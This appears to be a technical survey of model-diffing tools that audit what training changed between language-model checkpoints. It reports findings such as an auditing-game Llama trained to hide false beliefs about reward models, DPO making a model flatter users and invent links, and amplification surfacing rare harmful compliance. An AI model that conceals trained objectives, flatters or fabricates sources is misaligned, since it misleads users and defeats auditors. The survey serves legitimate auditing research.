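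Removing a targeted 10% of the training documents worked no better than removing a random 10% for any behavior except refusal. One run seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that run had failed to turn the base model into an assistant. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of all the documents did not make the model use such wording less. Stripping the bold markers out of the training documents didn't reduce bold text either.

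The ranking methods were at most partly at fault, because most of them could find the documents that caused a behavior when those documents formed a distinct set. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 harmless documents and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model misbehave more generally. The model trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random documents lowered this to 13.9%, removing those the probe ranked highest lowered it to 2.7%, and removing those the judge chose lowered it to zero.

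More likely, most of the seven behaviors have no such set. Training on coding problems alone brought out nearly all of them, even though coding problems contain little about politics or feelings. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned an assistant's habits during midtraining, and that almost any SFT data will bring them out together. Refusal was again the exception. Coding problems alone didn't increase it, but adding back the documents ranked highest for refusal did.

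These results come from a small-scale imitation of Olmo's SFT. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, and full training on the whole dataset might leave more specific traces. The results are consistent with the OLMo 2 case, because Xiao and Aranguri traced a change in refusal, the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could also filter. The success with OLMo 2 is therefore only weak evidence that a tester could trace a change in tone or political leaning.

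### Predicting what preference data will change

Goodfire has also tried working in the other direction, from the data to the behavior. *Predictive Data Debugging* explains the method in plain language, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers ran the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, through a Llama 3.1 8B model and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were more active on the preferred answers. They predicted that training would make these features more common in the model's answers, then trained the model with DPO and measured which features had become more common.

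For broad features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what changed (R² = 0.9). For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%. A lower figure is understandable because many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. As a check, the team planted talk of goblins in 5% of the training prompts, and the method found it.

The narrow predictions are more useful for an answer key because they include changes that an ordinary test would miss. After DPO, the model flattered users who sent it nonsensical theories about physics, but its results on general tests of flattery had hardly changed. If the key were based on those general tests, an auditor who correctly reported more flattery would be marked wrong. The model also gave more links when users asked about sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were made up.

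These narrow behaviors were easier to predict than to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them by adjusting the data or the training, and only the made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount. For the odd fan fiction, they filtered the relevant examples out of the DPO data, but the model still became more willing to write it. The SFT data turned out to contain a much larger group of similar examples. A tester who studies a single stage of training should therefore also search the data from earlier stages, because DPO may strengthen a behavior the model learned in SFT.

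### When training data can serve as a key

Training data can establish an entry when the behavior depends on identifiable examples, testing both checkpoints confirms that the behavior changed, and retraining without those examples reduces it more than retraining without randomly chosen ones. So far, changes in refusal are the clearest case. Preference data are easier to use than SFT data because each pair shows which of two answers the training favored. For broad habits of style and opinion, the data are mostly useful for deciding what to measure.

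The wording of each entry should match the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | What the key can say |
|---|---|
| A developer's claim, or a topic in the dataset | Nothing yet |
| A difference that replicates on fresh prompts | The behavior changed by this much on these prompts |
| The same, plus matching training examples | The behavior changed, and these examples are a likely cause |
| The same, plus retraining that beats random removal | The behavior changed, and these examples are a cause |

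The tester should also record how each entry got onto the list. If a sparse autoencoder suggested half the entries, a tool that uses sparse autoencoders will have an unfair advantage, and the tester should report that tool's score on the other half separately.

Freezing the list means saving it before anyone runs a tool, along with the prompts, the judge's instructions, the measured rates and the exact versions of both checkpoints. The tester can still investigate surprises later, and some will turn out to be real. These belong in a separate list with a later date, because adding a tool's findings to the original list would make that tool look better than it is.

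## Running tools that compare outputs and token probabilities

Once the answer key is frozen, the tester can start running tools. The easiest ones use only a model's output, meaning its written answers or the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. They don't need access to activations or weights, so some also work on commercial models available only through a company's service.

### Comparing written answers

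Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of finding differences between models' written answers. Both take one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and produce a list of hypotheses of the form "model A does this more than model B".

In one pipeline, a language model does the reading:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences it notices.
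2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It then groups descriptions with similar meanings into clusters.
3. Gemini sums up each cluster in one sentence.
4. The program assigns the sentence to whichever model most of the descriptions named, and drops the cluster if fewer than 65% of them agree.

The other pipeline uses a sparse autoencoder trained on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than on either of the models being compared. It runs every prompt and answer through Llama and records which autoencoder features activate on the answer. Features that activate on many more of one model's answers than the other's become candidates, which Gemini relabels from examples and turns into hypotheses.

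A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis favors, and the two answers appear in random order. Suppose that out of *n* prompts the judge picks the predicted model *r* times and the other model *w* times. Then:

frequency = (*r* + *w*) / *n*

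accuracy = *r* / (*r* + *w*)

Frequency is how often the behavior appears, and accuracy is how often it points to the right model when it does. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to (*r* − *w*)/*n*. A hypothesis that applies to a tenth of the prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The score therefore can't distinguish a rare but possibly dangerous behavior from a very slight tendency.

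Kempf and colleagues tested three pairs. These are some of the hypotheses from the clustering pipeline:

| Pair | Hypothesis about the second model | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| The same | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
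| The same | Makes up facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The same | Uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful advice in the first row came up on 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the right model all 17 times. If an auditor sorted the list by frequency, this hypothesis would rank far below the one about shorter answers, which describes a side effect of the training. The autoencoder pipeline also found the harmful advice, but it missed the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

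Neither pipeline found the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender. The training had worked, since the model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to bringing it out. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 more answers to each of those 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. A repeat with 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent about whether advice "especially for women" counted as an assumption about the user.

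The Qwen and Gemma copies are model organisms. Only the Gemini versions differed because of ordinary product development, so they are the study's only evidence about real releases. Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of the findings by searching the answers for table and equation markup. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change.

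The hypotheses for this pair were less accurate, however, averaging 63% for the clustering pipeline and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with more than 87% for both pipelines on the two model organisms. The findings were also less interesting. Three language models rated how much each hypothesis would matter to a practitioner if true, and the one about tables got 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. The pair also doesn't qualify as a public checkpoint pair, because the weights are secret and outsiders can't confirm that one version came from the other.

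In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on a public pair, Llama 3.1 8B and the version that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. They grouped prompts by subject and, for each group, had a language model propose one difference between the pair based on about 20 pairs of answers. Another language model then scored how well answers to new prompts fit the proposed difference, without being told which model wrote each answer. A proposed difference passed if the scores for Llama's answers and the DeepSeek version's answers differed significantly, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5%.

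On prompts from 135 categories of personality and opinion, an average of 108 of the 135 hypotheses passed, with an average AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a random answer from the model the description fits scores higher than one from the other model, so guessing gives 0.5. The method can evidently find many real differences in a public pair, but the number of hypotheses that pass is a poor measure of how much changed. On prompts meant to draw out stereotypes, about 25 of 50 hypotheses passed for the DeepSeek pair and 37 of 50 passed for a model with a few edited facts, even though the edits should be a much narrower change.

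A description can also pass the test without being correct. In an earlier check, Pope and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the right persona. But the hypotheses that didn't name it still had an average AUC of 0.90, because they described related traits. A tester who compares such findings with an answer key should therefore expect many near misses.

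### Letting an agent choose the prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what any of these methods can find. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* instead uses a language-model agent that writes its own prompts. The agent has ten turns, can request up to five answers at a time from each model, and must start by assuming that the models are identical. It ran 50 times on each pair, with a different opening prompt each time.

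The agent found more specific differences between Gemini releases than the fixed prompts had. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". The researchers spot-checked such findings but had no known correct answers to compare them with.

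They did have one for a set of artificial tests, in which one of two copies of a model changed its behavior under a certain condition, such as replying in French to short prompts. The agent was better at naming the behavior than the condition. For subtler changes, such as answers 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than an agent that saw only the altered copy. When the two copies were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

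Google DeepMind also tried the agent on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. The agent missed the assumption and reported that the model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer mentioned that it was an AI when safety was at stake. These differences seemed to be real, and the researchers attributed the result to the model organism, which they suspected had become slightly worse at everything. Their explanation is reasonable, but the agent chose its own prompts and could also have asked what to wear to a wedding, which might have revealed the assumption.

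### Counting the tokens that training boosted

Diff Mining, a method by Kocher and colleagues, runs both checkpoints over ordinary web text, so it doesn't need a behavior to appear in an answer. At each position in the text, it computes the logit difference for every token, Δ = logit after training − logit before training, and picks the *K* tokens with the largest Δ. It then counts how often each token was picked across all positions and gives the auditor a list of the tokens with the highest counts.

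Suppose that the vocabulary has only five tokens, *K* is 2, and the logits change like this:

| Text so far | cake | oven | door | sunny | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather today is" | **+1.2** | **+0.9** | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| "She opened the" | **+0.8** | **+1.5** | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| "In 1998 the company" | **+1.1** | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | **+0.6** |

The two largest increases in each row are in bold. "Cake" gets a count of 3, "oven" 2 and "and" 1, so the auditor would suspect that the training was related to baking. The model still wouldn't write "The weather today is cake", because "cake" starts so far behind other tokens that a rise of 1.2 makes no visible difference. Detecting such hidden changes is the method's main advantage over reading answers.

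Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions in total, and a *K* of 100. For a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. But the logit of "Applied", which has little to do with baking, also rose at 20,179, so a rise means little on its own. The program returns 100 tokens even for a pair with no meaningful difference, so a tester should first run it on a null pair to see what such a result looks like.

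The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game, a contest to find out what researchers had hidden in a model. The researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish. Diff Mining's list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, among them "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic". Running Diff Mining on different text exposed other beliefs. Multilingual text produced color words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and math problems produced "odds", which matches one about how to write probabilities.

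This is impressive for a single pass with no hints, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would learn that chocolate is relevant to this model's behavior, but not that the model puts it in the wrong recipes. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief that reward models give high scores to answers that reassure users about how hard math is. The token list is best used as a set of leads to follow up with prompts.

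Kocher and colleagues present this test under the heading of real-world fine-tunes, together with a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, but researchers planted the behavior in both. The one clear result on an ordinary public release is a short appendix example on the Llama 70B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning (also the parent of the smaller R1 1776). The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". The finding is correct, but thinking aloud is the largest and best-known difference between this model and its parent, so the example is weak evidence that the tool can find subtle differences.

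Public pairs usually combine several changes. For such cases, Kocher and colleagues have a variant that groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. On the model trained on both baking and Python comments, one group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents.

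### Amplifying the difference

The same logit differences can also make a rare behavior more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) proposes writing answers from exaggerated logits:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Suppose a model will begin its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure". Training lowers the logit of "Sorry" from 6.0 to 5.0 and raises that of "Sure" from 1.0 to 2.5, so the chance of "Sure" rises from 0.7% to 7.6%. With α = 1, both amplified logits are 4.0, and the chance of "Sure" becomes 50%. The program repeats this calculation for every token of the answer.

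In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about marriage once in 10,000 tries, and amplification raised this to once in 30. Goodfire also tested a natural pair, OLMo 2 1B before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier checkpoint refused one harmful request all 50,000 times it was tried, while the later one complied once in 100. A checkpoint from 5% of the way through that training still refused every time, but its amplified version complied once in 25. This is good evidence that amplification can expose an unintended change, though it comes from a single prompt and the answers were mild, such as "Your birthday is meaningless."

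The method exaggerates behaviors on purpose, so it can't measure how common they are. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) addresses this by mixing the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version to estimate how often the original model shows rare harmful behaviors.

Choosing α takes some trial and error, since too high a value produces nonsense. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for the early OLMo checkpoint, which had barely changed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same α pushes different fine-tuned models by different amounts, so using the same value on two pairs doesn't make their results comparable. The paper also runs the method in reverse, pushing away from the fine-tuned model to bring back failures that fine-tuning suppressed. This could be useful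 on a pair whose later checkpoint had extra safety training.

### Comparing predictions on existing text

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for the kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They ran pairs of models over about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents. For each word, they recorded the probability each model gave it, along with 768 numbers representing the word's meaning in context. A sparse autoencoder trained on these records sorted the words into groups, and the researchers kept the groups for which the two models' probabilities clearly differed. A language model then named each group.

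Unlike most of these methods, BehaviorBox was tested mainly on public models. Llama 2 7B Chat predicted the text much less well than its base model overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups where the two models differed. These included narrative styles, web markup and certain grammatical constructions. The DPO version of OLMo 2 7B predicted set phrases such as "have a word with" better than its base model did.

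These differences are real but of little use in a safety audit, because they concern how well a model predicts other people's writing, and a model can be good at predicting a refusal without ever refusing. Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether some of the groups carried over to what the models write. For Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B, they correctly predicted which model would use a word or symbol more often in six of eight cases, but most of the eight concerned punctuation, spacing or markup.

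### What each tool can find on a public pair

| Tool | What it reads | Must the models share a tokenizer? | Finds most easily | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered descriptions | Answers | No | Length, tone, layout | Behaviors that few prompts bring out |
| Autoencoder on answers | Answers | No | Particular words, symbols and topics | Broad qualities such as length |
| Agent with its own prompts | Answers | No | Specific quirks | The exact condition that sets them off |
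| Diff Mining | Logits on existing text | Yes | The vocabulary of a narrow topic | Behaviors with no typical words |
| Amplification | Logits while writing | Yes | Rare behaviors on prompts the tester already has | How common the behavior is |
| BehaviorBox | Word probabilities on existing text | No | Phrases and punctuation | Refusals, advice and other conduct |

A tokenizer is the part of a model that cuts text into tokens. If two models cut text differently, their logits refer to different tokens, so you can't directly subtract one model's logits from the other's. BehaviorBox instead uses word probabilities, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities of each word's tokens. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally share a tokenizer, but two successive versions of a product may not.

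Formatting is a bigger problem on public pairs, because developers change it in almost every release and it affects nearly every answer. Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that finds the points in an answer where two models' token probabilities differ most and has each model continue from there. On the Gemini pair, it mostly found formatting differences, such as two dollar signs around an equation instead of one, or headings instead of bold text. Testers can reduce the problem by stripping markup from both sets of answers before running a tool on them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues more broadly that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base fails to isolate the unusual behaviors auditors are looking for.

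The choice of prompts matters most for behaviors that depend on a narrow condition. For example, the change that Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2 7B appears only when a harmful request comes with a writing instruction. Few of 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts would combine the two, so the tools that read the answers would probably miss the change. Adding more prompts of this kind because they are in the answer key would give the tool a hint that an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't have. A fairer test would cover many kinds of request and instruction, chosen without looking at the key.

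## Running tools that compare activations and weights

A tester who has downloaded both checkpoints can compare their activations and weights as well as their outputs. Activations may hold information that never appears in an answer, and the weights contain every change that training made. However, the tools for comparing them produce long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret.

### Averaging the activation difference

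The simplest of these tools is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It runs both checkpoints over 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and records the activations *h* at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions *j*, it then computes

δ(*j*) = average over all texts of [*h*(*j*) after training − *h*(*j*) before training]

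The texts are unrelated to the training, so averaging mostly removes what is specific to each text. It leaves whatever training added to the activations regardless of the subject.

One way to read δ is to turn it into words. The program gives the trained model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark, replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ, and records which tokens the model predicts next. The other way is steering, which adds a scaled copy of δ to the activations while the model answers ordinary prompts. For a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about baking a cake.

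The team tested the tool on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice in one field, six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent received the predicted tokens and some steered answers, and could then send a few prompts to both checkpoints. A grader given the training objective scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the description got the broad objective right.

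| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad objective right | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the tool | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the tool | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the tool did better with no prompts than the agent without it did with 50, except on the guessing game. The agent without the tool also did very well there, because those models' responses openly discuss the game.

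The team suspected that the tool worked so well because the organisms had overfitted. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always making cake-related text slightly more likely. To test this, they ran the trained model with its activations along δ reset to the original model's values. The model got worse at predicting its training documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

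If that explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the trace. When there were as many unrelated texts as training documents, no agent averaged a score above 2. The added text also made the models believe the false facts less firmly. This effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the other two models.

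### What the same tool finds after ordinary training

The team then tried the tool on the public base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reported the results in an appendix. They measured how many of the predicted tokens were relevant to chat training and how closely the steered answers resembled chat data. On both measures, δ generally did no better than a baseline.

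The apparent exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where a grader marked seven tokens as relevant. All seven were Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of" and "under the condition", and all came from one of the five positions. The phrases might be common in Qwen's training data, but nobody outside Alibaba can check. The grader also had only a general description of chat training, and in a baseline for Llama 3.2 1B it accepted "import", "def" and "#" as signs of that training.

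The training data for these models are private, so the team used OLMo 2's SFT dataset as a stand-in. A tester could avoid needing a stand-in by running the tool on OLMo 2 itself, which the team did not do.

The appendix also covers three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that reads images. Other researchers had trained one on biomedical images, one on pictures of food and one on satellite pictures. This training is closer to how a company might adapt a model to its own field. The predicted tokens contained almost no trace of it, and the steered answers contained a small trace. Even so, an agent that saw only the tool's results clearly outperformed an agent with 50 prompts and no tool.

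Letting the first agent send five prompts made it perform worse, about as poorly as the agents without the tool. It often mentioned the right answer after reading the tool's results, then got sidetracked. The agents couldn't send images, so they described pictures in words and asked both models about them, but the two models gave similar replies. The prompt "Tell me about this image", with no image attached, would have worked better. The original model usually replied that there was no image, while the trained versions often described one of the kind they had been trained on.

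A tester should therefore not expect the 91% success rate to carry over to public pairs. In another experiment, the team compared a base model with an assistant that had received both ordinary post-training and narrow training on false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, so a short period of narrow training left a more visible trace than all of the post-training. If the tool finds nothing in a public pair, the change was probably broad and may still have been large.

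### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can separate a broad change into parts. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with a single dictionary of features. For each piece of text, it calculates one set of amounts *z*, which says how active each feature is, and uses it to approximate both models' activations:

*h*(base) ≈ *b*(base) + Σ *z*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base)

*h*(chat) ≈ *b*(chat) + Σ *z*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat)

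The two models share the amounts, but each has its own direction *d*ⱼ for every feature and its own constant *b*. If a feature's direction has a similar length in both models, both use the feature. If the length is zero in the base model, chat training appears to have created the feature. Lindsey and colleagues, who proposed crosscoders in 2024, found many such "chat-only" features.

Most of them may be artifacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. In the original design, an active feature costs

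*z*ⱼ × (length of *d*ⱼ(base) + length of *d*ⱼ(chat))

Suppose both models represent "refusal" equally strongly, with *z* = 1 and directions of length 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the models share one refusal feature or each have their own. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, training may produce two, and the tester will then see a "chat-only" refusal feature even though the base model represents refusal just as strongly. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

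The penalty can also make the crosscoder miss a concept, such as refusal, if the base model represents it only weakly. The penalty for keeping a base direction may then exceed the gain in accuracy, so training shrinks the direction to zero and leaves the concept in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to explain.

Minder and colleagues offer a test and a repair. The test, called Latent Scaling, takes the direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

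The fix, called BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and instead keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text, setting the rest to zero. Two copies of a refusal feature then take up two of the limited places instead of one, so training favors the shared version.

### Gemma before and after chat training

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind labeled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the Latent Scaling test. The BatchTopK version found fewer chat-only features, and most of those passed.

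Many of the surviving features are easy to understand. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to prompts built on stereotypes, so the model seems to have several grounds for refusal. Others respond when the user says something false, asks for an answer of a certain length, or leaves out information the model needs. Another feature reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which suggests it tracks questions about the model itself.

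To test whether these features matter, the researchers added the contributions of chosen features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over tokens 2 to 10 of each answer, adding the half of the features with the most chat-specific directions closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the original kind of crosscoder, ranking features by the length of their directions didn't identify the ones that mattered.

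This is good evidence that the features as a group contribute to chat behavior, but they don't account for all of it. Using every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap in those early tokens and 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activations the crosscoder didn't reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the dictionary did.

The chat format also explains a large part of the result. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those tokens alone closed about as much of the gap as using the more chat-specific half of the features. Comparing two checkpoints that both use the chat format, such as an SFT model and its DPO version, would avoid most of this problem.

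An auditor also can't tell from a crosscoder whether training created a concept or made the model use an existing one on different text. They can report that the chat model has a feature for false statements by the user, but not that the base model couldn't recognize them. The detailed results come from the middle layer of one small model, although Minder and colleagues saw similar differences between the two kinds of crosscoder in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained for reasoning and medicine.

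### Gemma before and after one round of preference training

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare two assistant models, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and a version of it trained further with SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that this training moved the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, while its scores for math and exam knowledge held steady. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become more capable or had only learned to look better to voters.

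In the crosscoder comparison, the later model showed more emphasis on safety (+32.8%) and less on references to itself (−44.1%) and on handling hallucinations (−68.5%). The last figure is the most useful lead for an auditor, because users who vote on an answer may not notice a made-up fact. But the percentages describe categories of features, so they don't show that the later model makes up more facts. A tester would have to ask both models questions likely to elicit made-up facts and count the errors before adding anything to an answer key.

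That check would take fairly little work here because both checkpoints share a chat format and differ by a single stage of training. The SimPO paper also includes a DPO version trained from the same starting model, which could show whether an effect is specific to SimPO or comes from preference training in general.

### Crosscoders on unrelated models

The most thoroughly checked crosscoder findings come from models that are not checkpoint pairs. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. They reserved about 5% of the dictionary for features that only one model may use and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data with known differences, this design found more of the true differences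 than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false ones.

In Qwen, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it write something close to propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. They steered each feature at several strengths on 30 prompts and had another language model rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

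GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing on copyright grounds. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When they weakened it, the model tried to produce texts it would otherwise have refused, but mostly made them up. Earlier work had led them to expect the political features but not this one, so it is better evidence than those features that the tool can find something nobody was looking for.

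The results depend partly on the crosscoder's training run. In five runs with different random starts or shares of reserved features, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, two or three times. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to list possible differences between the models, which other tests must then confirm.

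They also report that their method can work poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version. In early experiments on such pairs, they encountered "mirror features", which are probably duplicates like those Minder and colleagues found. So the version of the tool with the best-tested findings may not suit such pairs.

### Splitting the weight difference into directions

WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights*, starts from the weights. A layer of a network multiplies the incoming activation *a* by a table of weights *W*. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's table from the later one's gives the change, Δ*W*. Singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simple changes, ordered from largest to smallest:

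Δ*W* · *a* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *a*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *a*)*u*₂ + …

For each term, the layer now adds the direction *u* to its output in proportion to how much of the pattern *v* the input contains, and σ sets the strength. For example, if Δ*W* has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), a single term covers the whole change because both rows are multiples of (1, 2). An input of (1, 2) then shifts the output by (10, 5), while an input of (2, −1) doesn't shift it.

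WeightWatch takes the 20 largest terms from each of two tables in every layer and keeps their *u* directions. To interpret a direction, it runs the fine-tuned model on a large collection of chats and finds those whose activations point most strongly along or against that direction.

The method was tested on the unlearned models, which had extra training to make them forget a topic. The program first recorded the normal range for each direction on chats that didn't involve the topic, then flagged any exchange that fell outside it. It flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter with the model trained to forget the books, 95% of those about harmful subjects with the circuit-breaker model, and 36% of those about biological and cyber threats with Zephyr-RMU. It flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary chats.

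These figures show that the directions respond to the topic. They don't test whether an auditor could have named it, because the researchers had to know the topic to remove it from the first set of chats. In a more realistic test, they left the chats unfiltered and read the most extreme ones. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. This approach works only if the topic comes up in the chats.

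### What WeightWatch found in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The researchers used a million chats for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they had GPT-5.1 summarize the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring chats in a label of at most ten words. The table shows how many of the roughly 1,000 to 1,200 labels per model contain a given word.

| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
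|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| "math" or "formula" | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| "step" | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| "politics" or "political" | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "Midjourney" | 3 | 5 | 1 |

It is odd that Midjourney, a program that makes images from written descriptions, turned up in all three models. *Watch the Weights* found Midjourney prompts in OLMo's training data, which gives the result some support.

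The researchers also checked two findings against the models' behavior. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition math problems, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%, which is consistent with the counts for "step".

Both checks compare the three assistants with one another, not with their own base models. They confirm that Qwen tends to use emoji, but to learn whether post-training caused this, a tester would have to run the same 50 prompts on Qwen's base model. The number of directions is also a poor guide to how often a model shows a behavior, since OLMo has fewer emoji directions than Llama but uses emoji about four times as often.

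The check against OLMo's data, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Math and political content were both fairly common in that data, but math accounted for only 15 directions and politics for none. Midjourney prompts and Chinese ideological content each made up about 0.1% of the data, but the prompts accounted for three directions and the ideological content for none. So an auditor can't infer that a topic was missing from the training because it has no direction, or that it was common because it has several.

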